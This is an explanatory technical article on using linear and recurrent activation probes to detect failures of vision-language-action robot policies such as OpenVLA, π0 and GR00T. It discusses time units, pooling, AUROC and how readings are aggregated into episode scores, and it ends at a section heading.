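# Using activation probes to monitor robots and other agents over the course of an episode

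## What does a probe read in an agent that acts?

An activation probe is a small statistical model that predicts some quantity from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers in computer vision and language modelling use probes to find out which concepts a network represents. When the network controls a robot, a probe can also monitor the robot as it acts, outputting a number that should rise when the attempt is going wrong, ideally early enough for the robot to stop or a person to take over.

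Most of the robot controllers in this research are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. They fail often. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), which introduced multitask failure probes for VLAs, reports success rates of up to 80–90% on tasks from training and 30–60% on new ones. A probe on an image classifier gives one answer per image, but a robot's network runs dozens of times in a single attempt at a task, and the probe has new activations to read each time. Much of the method's difficulty comes from this repetition.

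### From camera to motor and back

Suppose a robot arm has to put a pot on a stove. Its *policy* is the network that maps observations to actions. An observation consists of one or more camera images, the instruction and often the robot's joint angles. One run of the policy on one observation is a *policy call*, and it produces an *action chunk*, a sequence of H future actions. Each action is a motor command for one *control timestep*, which is one tick of the robot's control loop. The robot executes the first H′ actions, the cameras take new images, and the next policy call begins. An *episode*, or rollout, is the whole attempt, from the first image until the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

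In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues ran a simulated robot at 20 control timesteps per second with eight actions per chunk. Each chunk lasted 400 milliseconds, while the policy call took 54. A 20-second attempt therefore has 400 control timesteps but only 50 policy calls. If the gripper loses the pot just after a call, the network's activations cannot reflect the loss until the next images arrive, up to 400 milliseconds later.

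Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. Its hardest suite, LIBERO-10, has ten long tasks. The simulator ends an episode when the robot succeeds or reaches a time limit.

### How the policies differ

Developers build a VLA on top of a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet. An image encoder cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. The words of the instruction also become vectors, and together these form a sequence. Each slot in the sequence is a *token*. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word for slots that hold robot actions. VLAs handle images and instructions in much the same way, but they differ in how they produce an action.

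OpenVLA and π0-FAST output actions as tokens, much as a chatbot outputs words. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *OpenVLA*, divided each of a movement's seven dimensions into 256 bins, and their 7-billion-parameter model outputs one bin at a time. It plans one action per call and runs about six times per second on one graphics card. π0-FAST encodes a whole chunk of actions in its tokens. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, later gave OpenVLA an output layer that computes continuous values directly, so a finding about the original OpenVLA may not hold for its successor.

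π0 and its successor π0.5 attach a smaller network, the *action expert*, to the vision-language backbone (in π0, 300 million parameters beside 3 billion) and produce the chunk by flow matching. Flow matching starts from a chunk of random numbers and moves it in small steps towards a usable chunk of actions. At each step the network takes the observation and the still noisy chunk and outputs the direction of the next move. In symbols, with A for the chunk, o for the observation and v for the network's output, one step in π0 is

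A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

and ten such steps complete the chunk, which has 50 actions. The backbone needs to process the images and the instruction only once per policy call, whereas the action expert runs ten times. A probe on the backbone therefore meets one set of activations per call. A probe on the action expert meets 50 × 10 vectors, and Gu and colleagues reduced these to a single vector by averaging them or by keeping only the first or last along each dimension.

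GR00T, a family of models for humanoid and other robots, has a similar structure. In NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a vision-language backbone passes its output to a diffusion transformer, a network that also refines random numbers into actions. The backbone has 1.34 billion of the model's 2.2 billion parameters. Podolinsky and colleagues worked with a later version, GR00T-N1.7.

### From activations to a reading

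A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, passes its tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a correction to each token's vector. If z is the vector at layer i, the vector at the next layer is z + f(z), where f is the function that layer has learned. These intermediate vectors are the *activations*. Each vector had 2,048 numbers in the backbones that Podolinsky and colleagues probed.

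There is one such vector per token, and a single camera image can account for 256 tokens, so researchers usually average the vectors first. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, averaged over all tokens. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged separately over the tokens of each of two cameras and of the instruction, then joined the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers. Averaging probably makes small signs of failure harder to detect. Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe did poorly on a task of pouring coffee beans without spilling, and they suspect that a mistake confined to a small part of the image barely changes the activations. Averaging over hundreds of tokens would dilute that change further.

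Researchers have no settled rule for choosing which layer to probe. Gu and colleagues read the last layer. Podolinsky and colleagues read layer 18 in π0.5 and layer 16 in GR00T, and say they did not study the choice systematically.

A *linear probe* turns the activation vector z into a single number, the *reading*:

reading = w·z + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and b is a constant. If z had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and training produced w = (0.2, 0.1, −0.4) and b = 0.5, the reading would be 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6. A real probe computes the same sum over a few thousand entries. Some probes add another layer or a memory of earlier policy calls, but their input is the same.

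The meaning of the 0.6 depends on the labels. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their probe to predict how much of the task remains. They took 300 successful demonstrations, 50 for each of six simulated tasks, passed every observation through the policy and stored the activations. For moment t of a demonstration of length T, the label was 1 − t/T, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Nobody had to annotate anything, because the labels were computed from t and T. They then fitted w and b by linear regression. A reading of 0.6 would mean that 60% of the task remains. If an average successful run would be nearly finished by then, something has gone wrong.

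Other groups train on failures. Gu and colleagues labelled each whole episode as a success or a failure. Podolinsky and colleagues also used a Gemini model to mark the moment in the videos when the decisive mistake becomes apparent.

Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the policy's weights frozen, so the robot moves exactly as it would without a probe until somebody acts on an alarm. For the same reason, researchers can train probes on recordings. If developers retrain the policy, its activations may shift, and the probe needs retraining as well.

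### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

Researchers judge a monitor by having it score episodes whose outcomes they know. Suppose it gives each of nine episodes one score, where a higher score means failure is more likely. The four failed episodes score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The five successful ones score 0.65, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1.

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches three of the four failures, a *true-positive rate* of 75%. It also raises an alarm in one of the five successes, a *false-positive rate* of 20%. With a threshold of 0.28, it catches every failure, but the false-positive rate doubles to 40%. Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, which makes monitors hard to compare.

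The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random failed episode scores higher than a random successful one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The failures at 0.9 and 0.7 each outscore all five successes, the one at 0.6 outscores four and the one at 0.3 outscores three, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

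Researchers compute AUROC in two ways. *Episode-level* AUROC compares whole episodes, usually by the highest score each one reached, and *state-level* AUROC compares individual moments. The episode-level figure can make a monitor look better than it is, because a score that rises only after the pot has hit the floor counts as much as one that rose beforehand.

### Why look inside the policy

One reason to probe the activations is that the policy computes them anyway, so a probe adds little time. Gu and colleagues measured an overhead of less than a millisecond per call for their probes. Another reason is that the activations combine the images with the instruction, and whether an outcome is a failure depends on the instruction. For example, a pot in the sink is a mistake if the robot was told to put it on the stove, but not if it was told to put it in the sink.

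Gu and colleagues also had direct evidence that the activations contain useful information. They projected the activations of π0-FAST onto a two-dimensional map and followed an episode in which the robot drops a pot halfway through. The activations lay outside the region where failing episodes gather until the drop, then moved into it. Failures from quite different tasks lay in the same region. On a real robot arm, however, the map showed no clear separation between successes and failures.

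Several monitors use other signals. One approach looks for novelty, on the theory that a robot in unfamiliar surroundings is likely to fail. Another looks for disagreement among the policy's plans. STAC (Agia and colleagues, 2024) compares the unexecuted part of the previous action chunk with the start of the new one; if they diverge, the policy may be failing. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which combines the two ideas. It predicts failure when a run of unfamiliar observations coincides with high uncertainty over the next actions, and it needs no examples of failure. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to estimate task progress from video, frame by frame.

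Bhardwaj and colleagues compared these monitors on 600 simulated episodes of π0.5, half of them failures. They also trained the monitors on three of the six tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits. The figures are episode-level AUROCs.

| Monitor | What it reads | All six tasks | Tasks left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, novelty part | Camera images | 0.874 | 0.661 |
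| FIPER, uncertainty part | Planned actions | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| STAC | Planned actions | 0.477 | 0.482 |
| Robometer, as released | Video | 0.779 | not tested |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Video | 0.922 | not tested |
| FAIL-Detect, a novelty detector | Activations | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| SAFE-MLP probe | Activations | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Progress probe | Activations | 0.909 | 0.900 |

Image novelty worked well as a sign of failure until the tasks changed. Gu and colleagues had warned of this, because a general-purpose robot meets unfamiliar scenes all the time and often copes with them. Reading activations is not enough to solve the problem, since FAIL-Detect used the same activations as the two probes and its performance dropped as much as that of image novelty. The probes seem to do better because they learn to predict remaining progress and eventual failure, which mean roughly the same thing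 in every task, while unfamiliarity does not. Six tasks and one policy are a narrow base for that conclusion, but the comparison is fairly clean because it holds the activations fixed.

The table is less fair to some of the alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored the two parts of FIPER separately, although its designers meant them to work together. STAC looks useless in the table, and it was also near chance on π0 in Gu and colleagues' tests, but with π0-FAST it reached 0.85 on new tasks, the best result of any monitor in that setting. Its larger drawback is that the policy has to draw several plans at every call. Gu and colleagues drew ten, which made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST about 2.2 times slower. Robometer matched the probes once it was fine-tuned on successes and failures, but each judgement took 550 milliseconds, longer than a whole 400-millisecond chunk in Podolinsky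 and colleagues' set-up, while the progress probe took 0.026 milliseconds.

### What a probe cannot establish

A high AUROC shows that a probe can decode information about failure from the activations, but not that the policy uses that information. The network takes camera images as input, so its activations may encode anything visible in them, even if no action depends on it. For example, a probe could detect that a pot is on the floor while the policy still moves the empty gripper to the stove.

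Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, a vision-language model with no robot training that π0.5 is built on. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the probe on π0.5. They attribute the gap to π0.5's training on actions, which is plausible, but most of the signal was available without that training.

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what a network encodes from what it uses to produce actions. It tests for use by blocking the connections through which image or text tokens can influence the action, then counting how often the robot still succeeds. Such a test is needed if a probe's score is meant to explain the robot's next movement, but not if the monitor only has to raise an alarm.

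## Which unit of time should a score use?

A probe gets new activations only when the policy runs, so the policy call is the natural unit of time for a score. Published work also uses several other units, and "timestep" does not always mean the same thing. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, recorded OpenVLA's activations on five LIBERO-10 tasks, with clean and disturbed camera images. They index scores by environment step, which is one control timestep of the simulator and lasts 50 milliseconds. Podolinsky and colleagues index theirs by "policy step", which is one policy call and lasts 400 milliseconds in their main benchmark. *SAFE* uses t to count control timesteps when describing a rollout, but its formula for adding up readings makes sense only if t counts policy calls.

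The table lists the units in use, along with two that are shorter than a policy call.

| Unit | When new activations appear | What a score in this unit is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frame | Only for frames that the policy receives | Matching a reading to what was visible |
| Control timestep | Only at timesteps where a call begins | Matching a reading to a motor command |
| Policy call | Every time | Judging the attempt from the latest images |
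| Generated token | At every token, but from the same images | Finding which part of an action is uncertain |
| Flow-matching step | At every step, in the action expert only | Following how a planned movement takes shape |
| Fixed window | As often as calls fall inside it | Judging whether failure is close |
| Fraction of the episode | At calls | Comparing episodes of different lengths afterwards |

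### Frames, control timesteps and calls

Podolinsky and colleagues ran most of their tests on LIBERO-X, a benchmark that extends LIBERO with graded changes to the tasks and scenes. Let H′ be the number of actions the robot executes per call and f the number of control timesteps per second. Then

time between readings = H′ / f = 8 / 20 = 0.4 seconds

OpenVLA runs once per control timestep (H′ = 1), so a 20-second episode yields 400 readings instead of the 50 in Podolinsky and colleagues' set-up.

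Suppose the gripper drops a pot at control timestep 187, which is 9.35 seconds into a LIBERO-X episode. The latest call began at timestep 184, when the pot was still in the gripper, and the next begins at 192. A graph with control timesteps on its horizontal axis would repeat the same value from 184 to 191, so one reading would look like eight.

Copying readings like this hardly affects the AUROC, because the ranking of the scores stays the same, but it inflates the sample size. A confidence interval that treats the 400 points as independent is almost three times narrower than one based on the 50 actual readings. Even the 50 are not independent, since they come from one attempt and the scene changes little from one call to the next. Mahato and Ren therefore recommend estimating uncertainty by resampling whole episodes rather than single steps.

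Camera frames matter mostly because people and video models label failures by frame. Podolinsky and colleagues had Gemini find the failure in the full video and then narrow it down to a single frame in a slowed-down clip. These labels are more precisely timed than the readings. In the example, the labelled frame at 9.35 seconds falls between readings at 9.2 and 9.6 seconds, so that frame has no activation of its own. Gemini also described what the robot was doing in each three-second window, which spans seven or eight calls, so many different activations share one description.

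Recordings allow more frequent readings than a live robot does. Bhardwaj and colleagues passed every observation of their demonstrations through the policy, including moments when a robot running the policy would have been partway through a chunk. This doesn't harm a linear probe, which treats each activation separately, but a probe with memory is more sensitive to spacing. If it learned from readings 50 milliseconds apart and then receives them every 400 milliseconds, the scene changes roughly eight times as much between inputs as it did in training. Such a probe should probably be trained on readings spaced as they will be on the robot.

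A live monitor could also run the policy more often than the robot needs, just to read the activations, but the time each call takes limits how often it can do this. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, a call to GR00T took 54 milliseconds, slightly longer than a 50-millisecond control timestep, so a call at every second timestep would fit. That would produce 200 readings instead of 50 in 20 seconds, but it would keep the graphics card busy for more than half the time.

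The probe adds very little time. It took 0.12 milliseconds per reading on the graphics card and 0.9 on four processor threads. In simulation, the interval between calls is about seven times as long as the call and the probe together. On the real robot, which executes six actions per call at 50 per second, the interval is 120 milliseconds, about twice as long as the call and the probe. SAFE-MLP took only 0.034 milliseconds, but a faster probe brings little benefit because the next activation arrives no sooner. Speed becomes a problem for monitors that need much more computation. One baseline compares each new activation with all the stored training activations, which took 13 milliseconds on the graphics card and 369 on the processor. On the processor, it would take up nearly all of a 400-millisecond interval and overrun a 120-millisecond one.

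### Shorter units inside a call

OpenVLA produces a new set of activations for each of the seven tokens in an action, so 400 observations over 20 simulated seconds yield 2,800 sets. The extra sets add no information about the scene, because all seven tokens are based on the same images. They can differ in what they reveal about the action. For example, the network may assign a high probability to its choice in one dimension and a low one in another.

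In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues tested scores of this type, computed from the probabilities of the generated tokens rather than from activations. For each token with probability p, they computed −log p, which is larger for less likely tokens. They then took either the maximum or the average of these values over a call. Suppose six tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the seventh has 0.05. The maximum is 3.0, which comes from the seventh token, but the average is 0.52.

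On new tasks with π0-FAST, the maximum reached an AUROC of 0.69 and the average reached 0.58. With OpenVLA, both were close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.52. Gu and colleagues also compared the maximum and average of entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the possible tokens. Across both measures, both policies, the real robot, and familiar and new tasks, the maximum beat the average in 11 of 12 comparisons. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, and most of these scores are too weak to use. Still, one would expect this pattern if averaging hides the one token that matters.

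π0 generates each action chunk in ten flow-matching steps. The action expert's activations change at each step because the chunk goes from pure noise at the first to nearly finished at the tenth. Scoring each step could show how early the plan settles.

Because of the random start, running π0 twice on identical images gives different activations in the action expert, and so different readings. A probe on the backbone does not have this source of noise.

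### How much a 15-step window holds

Researchers often want to know whether failure is close, which requires a window. Mahato and Ren treat the 15 steps before a recorded failure as the period in which their score should be high. At 20 control timesteps per second, that is 0.75 seconds, and with OpenVLA it contains 15 readings. With eight actions per call, 15 timesteps contain 15/8 ≈ 1.9 readings: usually two, sometimes one. (Their formula includes both end points, so strictly the window has 16 steps, which always contain exactly two calls.)

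Podolinsky and colleagues chose their window in seconds and converted it into calls for each robot. Their 2.4-second window is six calls for GR00T in simulation and 20 on the real robot. For π0.5 they use ten calls, or 2.5 seconds, because its 250-millisecond interval does not divide 2.4 seconds evenly. The table gives conversions for these set-ups and for OpenVLA.

| Policy and robot | Actions per call | Time between readings | Readings in 15 control timesteps | Readings in 2.4 seconds | Readings in 20 seconds |
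|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 1 | 50 ms | 15 | 48 | 400 |
| π0.5, simulated | 5 | 250 ms | 3 | 9 or 10 | 80 |
| GR00T, simulated | 8 | 400 ms | 1 or 2 | 6 | 50 |
| GR00T, real robot | 6 | 120 ms | 2 or 3 | 20 | about 167 |

Anyone who copies "15 steps" from an OpenVLA experiment to a policy that plans in chunks has to choose between control timesteps and policy calls. Fifteen control timesteps leave one or two readings per failure to train on. Fifteen policy calls keep the number of readings the same, but with GR00T in simulation they cover six seconds, or 30% of a 20-second episode instead of about 4%. The probe then learns to recognise a failure up to six seconds away instead of less than a second away. Because these are different tasks, an AUROC from one experiment is weak evidence of how well a probe would do in the other.

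The effect of an alarm rule also depends on the unit. Mahato and Ren set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the readings from undisturbed runs, so about 5% of those readings exceed it. That is about 20 readings in an episode with 400 readings, and two or three in an episode with 50. A rule that requires three high readings in a row delays the alarm by 0.1 seconds with OpenVLA and by 0.8 seconds with GR00T in simulation.

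Changing the unit can even reverse a comparison. According to Podolinsky and colleagues' labels, GR00T's failures to grasp an object became apparent after an average of 4.7 seconds on the real robot and 12.0 seconds in LIBERO-X. But the real robot made more policy calls in that time, about 39 compared with 30 in LIBERO-X, so a probe on the real robot has more readings before the mistake.

Seconds are also ambiguous because they can be simulated or real. A simulator usually pauses while the policy computes, so 15 OpenVLA steps last 0.75 simulated seconds however slowly the network runs. At OpenVLA's speed of about six calls per second, computing those steps takes about 2.5 real seconds. In the physical world, a falling pot keeps falling during that time. The most useful report would specify a window's length in seconds, whether those seconds are simulated, and how many policy calls the window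 contains.

### Fractions of an episode

Episodes of different lengths can be compared by rescaling each one from 0 to 1, so that moment t becomes t/T, where T is the length of the episode. This is easy with a recording, but during an attempt nobody knows T, because it depends on when the robot will succeed, or whether it will. A graph may show that scores in failed episodes rise 60% of the way through, but an operator watching the robot could not tell when the episode had reached that point.

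Bhardwaj and colleagues had to solve this problem for their progress probe. Its training labels use the true length of each demonstration. For live use they replace the unknown length with μ, the average length of successful demonstrations:

score = reading − (1 − t/μ)

The part in brackets is the share of the task that an average successful run would have left. Suppose such a run takes 50 calls. At call 30 it would have 1 − 30/50 = 0.4 of the task left. If the probe reads 0.6, the score is 0.2, meaning that the robot is behind. But if the robot goes on to succeed after 75 calls, the share left at call 30 was 1 − 30/75 = 0.6, and the reading was right. The score of 0.2 came entirely from the difference between this episode's length and the average. The substitution makes the score computable, but it also makes a slow run that will succeed look like one that is failing.

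A live monitor can compute t/T, the fraction of the episode that has elapsed, when the episode's length is fixed in advance. This is the case in the real-robot tests of *SAFE*, where each task runs for a set number of control timesteps whatever the outcome. In LIBERO, success ends the episode, so only the time limit is known in advance. A live monitor can still compute the fraction of the time limit that has elapsed, but this equals t/T only if the attempt fails.

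Even for recordings, a fraction of an episode doesn't show how much time has passed. An operator who has to reach the robot needs that time in seconds. The real-robot tasks in *SAFE* range from 200 timesteps for closing a drawer to 500 for unfolding a cloth, so "halfway" is timestep 100 in one and 250 in the other. In Podolinsky and colleagues' data, attempts that run out of time end at 25.9 seconds in LIBERO-10 and 60 seconds in LIBERO-X, so an alarm 60% of the way through would come after 15.5 seconds in the first and 36 in the second.

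Groups also treat missed failures differently when they average detection times. In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues count a failure that never triggers an alarm as detected at 1, the end of the episode. Bhardwaj and colleagues define detection time only for detected failures. If a monitor catches half of all failures, each at 0.4 of the episode, its average detection time is 0.7 under the first rule and 0.4 under the second.

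### How many vectors become one

Even when the unit is the policy call, each call produces many vectors, which must be reduced to the single vector a probe needs. This step, called *pooling*, determines what information can reach the probe.

For a linear probe, Bhardwaj and colleagues' average over all tokens has an exact consequence. With n tokens and vectors z₁ to zₙ,

w·(z₁ + … + zₙ)/n + b = average of (w·zᵢ + b)

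Probing the averaged vector gives the same reading as probing each token separately and averaging the results. Suppose a probe trained to detect failure reads 0.9 on the eight of an image's 256 tokens that show coffee beans spilled on the table, and 0.1 on the rest. The average is 0.125, barely above the 0.1 of a clean scene. Including a second camera and 30 instruction tokens lowers it to 0.112. The real effect is probably less severe, because a transformer passes information between tokens and a spill can leave traces in many of them. Averaging also discards where in the image something happened and which camera recorded it.

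Podolinsky and colleagues preserve part of this by averaging the two cameras and the instruction separately, because the probe can then give each of the 6,144 numbers in the joined vector its own weight. It can, for instance, rely more on the wrist camera when evaluating a grasp. The instruction gains the most, since its 30 tokens out of 542 would contribute under 6% of a joint average but here supply a third of the numbers. The separate averages still lose locations within each image and differences between individual words. The vector also leaves out the action expert, so the probe has no direct access to the movement that the policy has just planned. In their comparison, all the learned and distance-based baselines that use activations take the same 6,144 numbers as input, so the comparison of probes is fair, but it doesn't show whether this way of pooling is better than another.

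Mahato and Ren usually keep only the last vector from each call to OpenVLA. They attach a *hook* to the model, a piece of code that runs whenever a chosen part of the network does. The hook copies a vector from inside one layer, after the layer has expanded its data to a larger size and before it compresses the data again. OpenVLA runs that layer once for each token it generates, and each time the hook overwrites its previous copy, so only the final vector is left after the last token. Their code then averages over any remaining positions, but there is usually just one.

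The only vector kept is the network's state as it chooses the last of the seven action tokens. The states for the other six tokens and the separate vectors for the image patches and words are discarded, but the final state can still contain information from all of them because the network uses the images, the instruction and its earlier tokens to generate the last one. This vector is closer to the action and further from the raw scene than an average over image tokens. Nobody has compared the two on the same episodes, so we don't know which is better for detecting failure.

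*SAFE* comes closest to a systematic test of pooling. Gu and colleagues considered four options: keeping the first vector, keeping the last, averaging them all, or concatenating the first and last. For OpenVLA and π0-FAST, the vectors belong to the generated tokens. The network computes the first vector after it has processed the images and instruction but before it has produced any of the action, and the last when the action is almost complete.

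π0 needs two such choices, because its 500 vectors form a grid of chunk positions by flow-matching steps. Keeping the first chunk position and the last flow-matching step, for example, selects a single vector, which belongs to the action the robot will execute next, at the point where that action is nearly final. The last chunk position belongs to an action far in the future, which the robot may never execute because it plans again first. Joining first and last along both dimensions keeps four of the 500 vectors. Averaging uses all 500, but mixes nearly random early steps with nearly finished late ones.

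According to the appendix, Gu and colleagues tried the first vector, the last and the average for OpenVLA and π0-FAST. For π0 on LIBERO, they tried the first, the last and the two joined together along each of the two dimensions, which makes nine combinations. For a reproduction of π0 on SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real-robot set-ups, they also tried the average along each dimension, which makes 16. Together with different learning rates and strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting), this gave each probe between 36 and 192 settings. They kept the setting with the highest AUROC on held-out episodes of the training tasks.

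This ablation is less informative than its size suggests. The appendix lists the candidate settings but not the AUROC each one reached, so we can't tell whether pooling made a large difference or hardly any. For the real robot, Gu and colleagues used the average without searching over pooling methods. The search also inflates the results on training tasks, because they used the same held-out episodes to choose the settings and to measure performance. The results on new tasks do not have this problem.

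A probe's designer must also choose which layer to read. None of the four groups combines several layers in one probe, and Gu and colleagues leave that to future work. The choice of layer may matter a good deal. Mahato and Ren's logistic probe, a linear probe whose output is mapped to a value between 0 and 1, reached an AUROC of 0.952 at layer 8, 0.801 at layer 10 and 0.972 at layer 16. These figures compare moments within failed episodes, and they are probably too high, because the training and test episodes started from identical simulator states. The dip at layer 10 is odd, given the strong result just two layers earlier. It could be a property of the network or an accident of the data, since each layer had its own set of rollouts. Mahato and Ren's software recorded one layer at a time, so covering all 32 would take 32 sets of rollouts. Recording every layer during the same rollouts would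 remove that source of variation and would mainly require more storage.

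## How do separate readings become a score for an episode?

A probe produces dozens or hundreds of readings over an episode, but an alarm compares a single number with a threshold. Suppose a short episode has five policy calls, with readings of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, where a higher reading means failure looks more likely. There are four simple ways to turn these readings into a failure score. A live monitor has only the readings so far, so the table gives the score after each call.

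| Rule | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 | Call 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Maximum | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The gripper may have almost lost the pot at the third and fourth calls and recovered its hold. In that case the last value is the most accurate score, because it drops back to 0.3, while the maximum stays at 0.8 and produces a false alarm. But the same readings could also come from a pot that fell and rolled out of the cameras' view. Then the maximum catches the failure, which the last value misses.

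In a second episode, the robot gets stuck against a drawer and every reading is 0.45. The mean is 0.45 and the sum is 2.25, both slightly higher than in the first episode, but the maximum is much lower. If the robot failed in the second episode and recovered in the first, the mean and the sum rank the two episodes correctly, but the maximum does not. The same probe can therefore have a different AUROC depending on the rule.

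The mean is weakest when a failure is sudden and comes late. After 49 readings of 0.1, a reading of 0.9 raises the mean only to 0.116. The sum also grows with the length of the episode, so 50 harmless readings of 0.1 add up to 5, more than twice the total for the episode with the pot.

The sum also depends on how often the policy runs. Suppose the robot in the first episode had behaved the same way but made an extra call between each pair of consecutive calls, and each extra reading fell halfway between its neighbours. The nine readings would add up to 4.0 instead of 2.1. The mean would barely change, from 0.42 to 0.44, and the maximum and last value would stay the same. A threshold for a sum therefore suits only one call rate. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA made eight times as many calls per simulated second as GR00T, so the same average reading would give a sum eight times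 as large over the same simulated time.

More frequent calls can also raise the maximum, because each call adds another chance of a stray high reading. If each reading in a successful episode had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 40% of successful episodes with 50 readings would trigger an alarm, as would 63% of those with 100. Neighbouring readings tend to be similar, so the real increase would be smaller.

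*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reports both the last value and the maximum for the same episodes. In these episodes, OpenVLA attempted ten tasks from another LIBERO suite, with changes to the camera, lighting, layout or instruction. It succeeded in 751 episodes and failed in 649. The monitor outputs a risk between 0 and 1 after each action. After 60 actions, the latest risk was 0.5 or higher in 71% of the episodes that eventually failed and 13% of those that succeeded. The maximum risk up to that point was 0.5 or higher in 84% of the failures, but also in 51% of the successes. Using the same threshold for both is a little unfair to the maximum, which needs a higher one because it keeps every peak.

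A monitor can also average the activations before the probe reads them. At each action, Zhu and colleagues take one vector from OpenVLA's last layer. They average these vectors from the tenth action to the current one, compress the average to 32 numbers and pass it to a logistic model, along with statistics about the robot's movements and the predicted type of disturbance. Averaging reduced the typical change in estimated risk from one action to the next from 3.52 percentage points to 0.70. Much of this reduction is expected from averaging alone, because after 60 actions the newest vector is one of 51 and makes up only 2% of the average. This also makes the score slow to respond to a sudden mistake.

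### SAFE-MLP adds up the readings

*SAFE* introduced two designs that later papers use as standard baselines. The first, SAFE-MLP, uses a sum. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network, in this case with two layers. It turns the activation vector z from one policy call into a number g(z). The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), then maps this number to a reading between 0 and 1. The failure score after t calls is

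s_t = σ(g(z₁)) + σ(g(z₂)) + … + σ(g(z_t))

The network processes each call separately, and only the sum connects them. Every term is positive, so the score can never fall. If the robot recovers from a mistake, the score still rises, only more slowly.

For training, Gu and colleagues give each episode a label y, which is 1 for failure and 0 for success, and apply it to every call in the episode, including those before anything went wrong. Training minimises the loss

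L = Σ_i [ y_i · Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y_i) · Σ_t s_t ]

where i runs over the episodes. After t calls the score must lie between 0 and t. The loss therefore measures how far a failed episode's scores fall short of the upper limit, and how far a successful episode's scores rise above zero.

For the five readings at the start of this section, the running sums are 0.1, 0.3, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.1, which add up to 5.3. The loss is 5.3 if the episode succeeded and (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) − 5.3 = 9.7 if it failed.

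Early readings have the most influence on this loss. The first reading is part of all five running sums and the last is part of only one, so the same 5.3 can be written as

5 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3 = 5.3

Training therefore pushes hardest for high readings at the start of failed episodes, when the robot may not have made a mistake yet.

The loss also doesn't train the readings to be probabilities. Suppose the robot reaches a certain state in many episodes, and 30% of them go on to fail. Leaving aside the weight for position, a reading of p in that state has an average loss of

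0.3 · (1 − p) + 0.7 · p = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is lowest at p = 0. If 70% of the episodes failed, the best reading would be 1. The loss therefore favours extreme readings even when the outcome is quite uncertain. (Gu and colleagues also weight failures and successes to balance their numbers, which moves the tipping point away from 50% but does not change the pattern.)

### SAFE-LSTM learns what to remember

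In SAFE-LSTM, training determines how to combine the calls. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a memory vector m, here with 256 numbers, which it updates at each call:

m_t = f_t · m_{t−1} + i_t · u_t

Here u_t is new content based on the latest activations, f_t sets how much of the old memory to keep, and i_t sets how much of the new content to add. Both f_t and i_t have a separate value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the memory.

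Several of the simple rules are special cases of this update. If f and i were always 1, the memory would be a running sum of the new content. If f were 0, only the latest content would remain, and values in between would produce a sum in which older calls gradually fade. An LSTM can change f and i at every call, so it could in principle store the moment when the gripper closed and use it much later. A final layer and a sigmoid turn the memory into the score:

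s_t = σ(LSTM(z₁, …, z_t))

The training loss is the cross-entropy, summed over all calls:

L = − Σ_i Σ_t [ y_i · log s_t + (1 − y_i) · log(1 − s_t) ]

*SAFE* prints this formula without the minus sign, which must be a misprint, because minimising the printed version would reward confident wrong answers. With the minus sign, a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 at a call in a failed episode and 1.61 at a call in a successful one. In the state from which 30% of episodes fail, the average loss is lowest at a score of 0.3 (again ignoring the class weights), so a perfectly trained network would output a probability.

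Unlike the sum, the LSTM's score can fall during an episode. Gu and colleagues therefore judge an episode by its *maximum so far*:

s̄_t = max(s₁, …, s_t)

Scoring an episode by its maximum matches how an alarm works, because once the alarm has stopped the robot, it no longer matters whether the score would have fallen again. With a constant threshold, an episode triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum score exceeds the threshold. The rule makes no difference for SAFE-MLP because its score only rises, so the latest score is always the maximum.

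### What the SAFE experiments found

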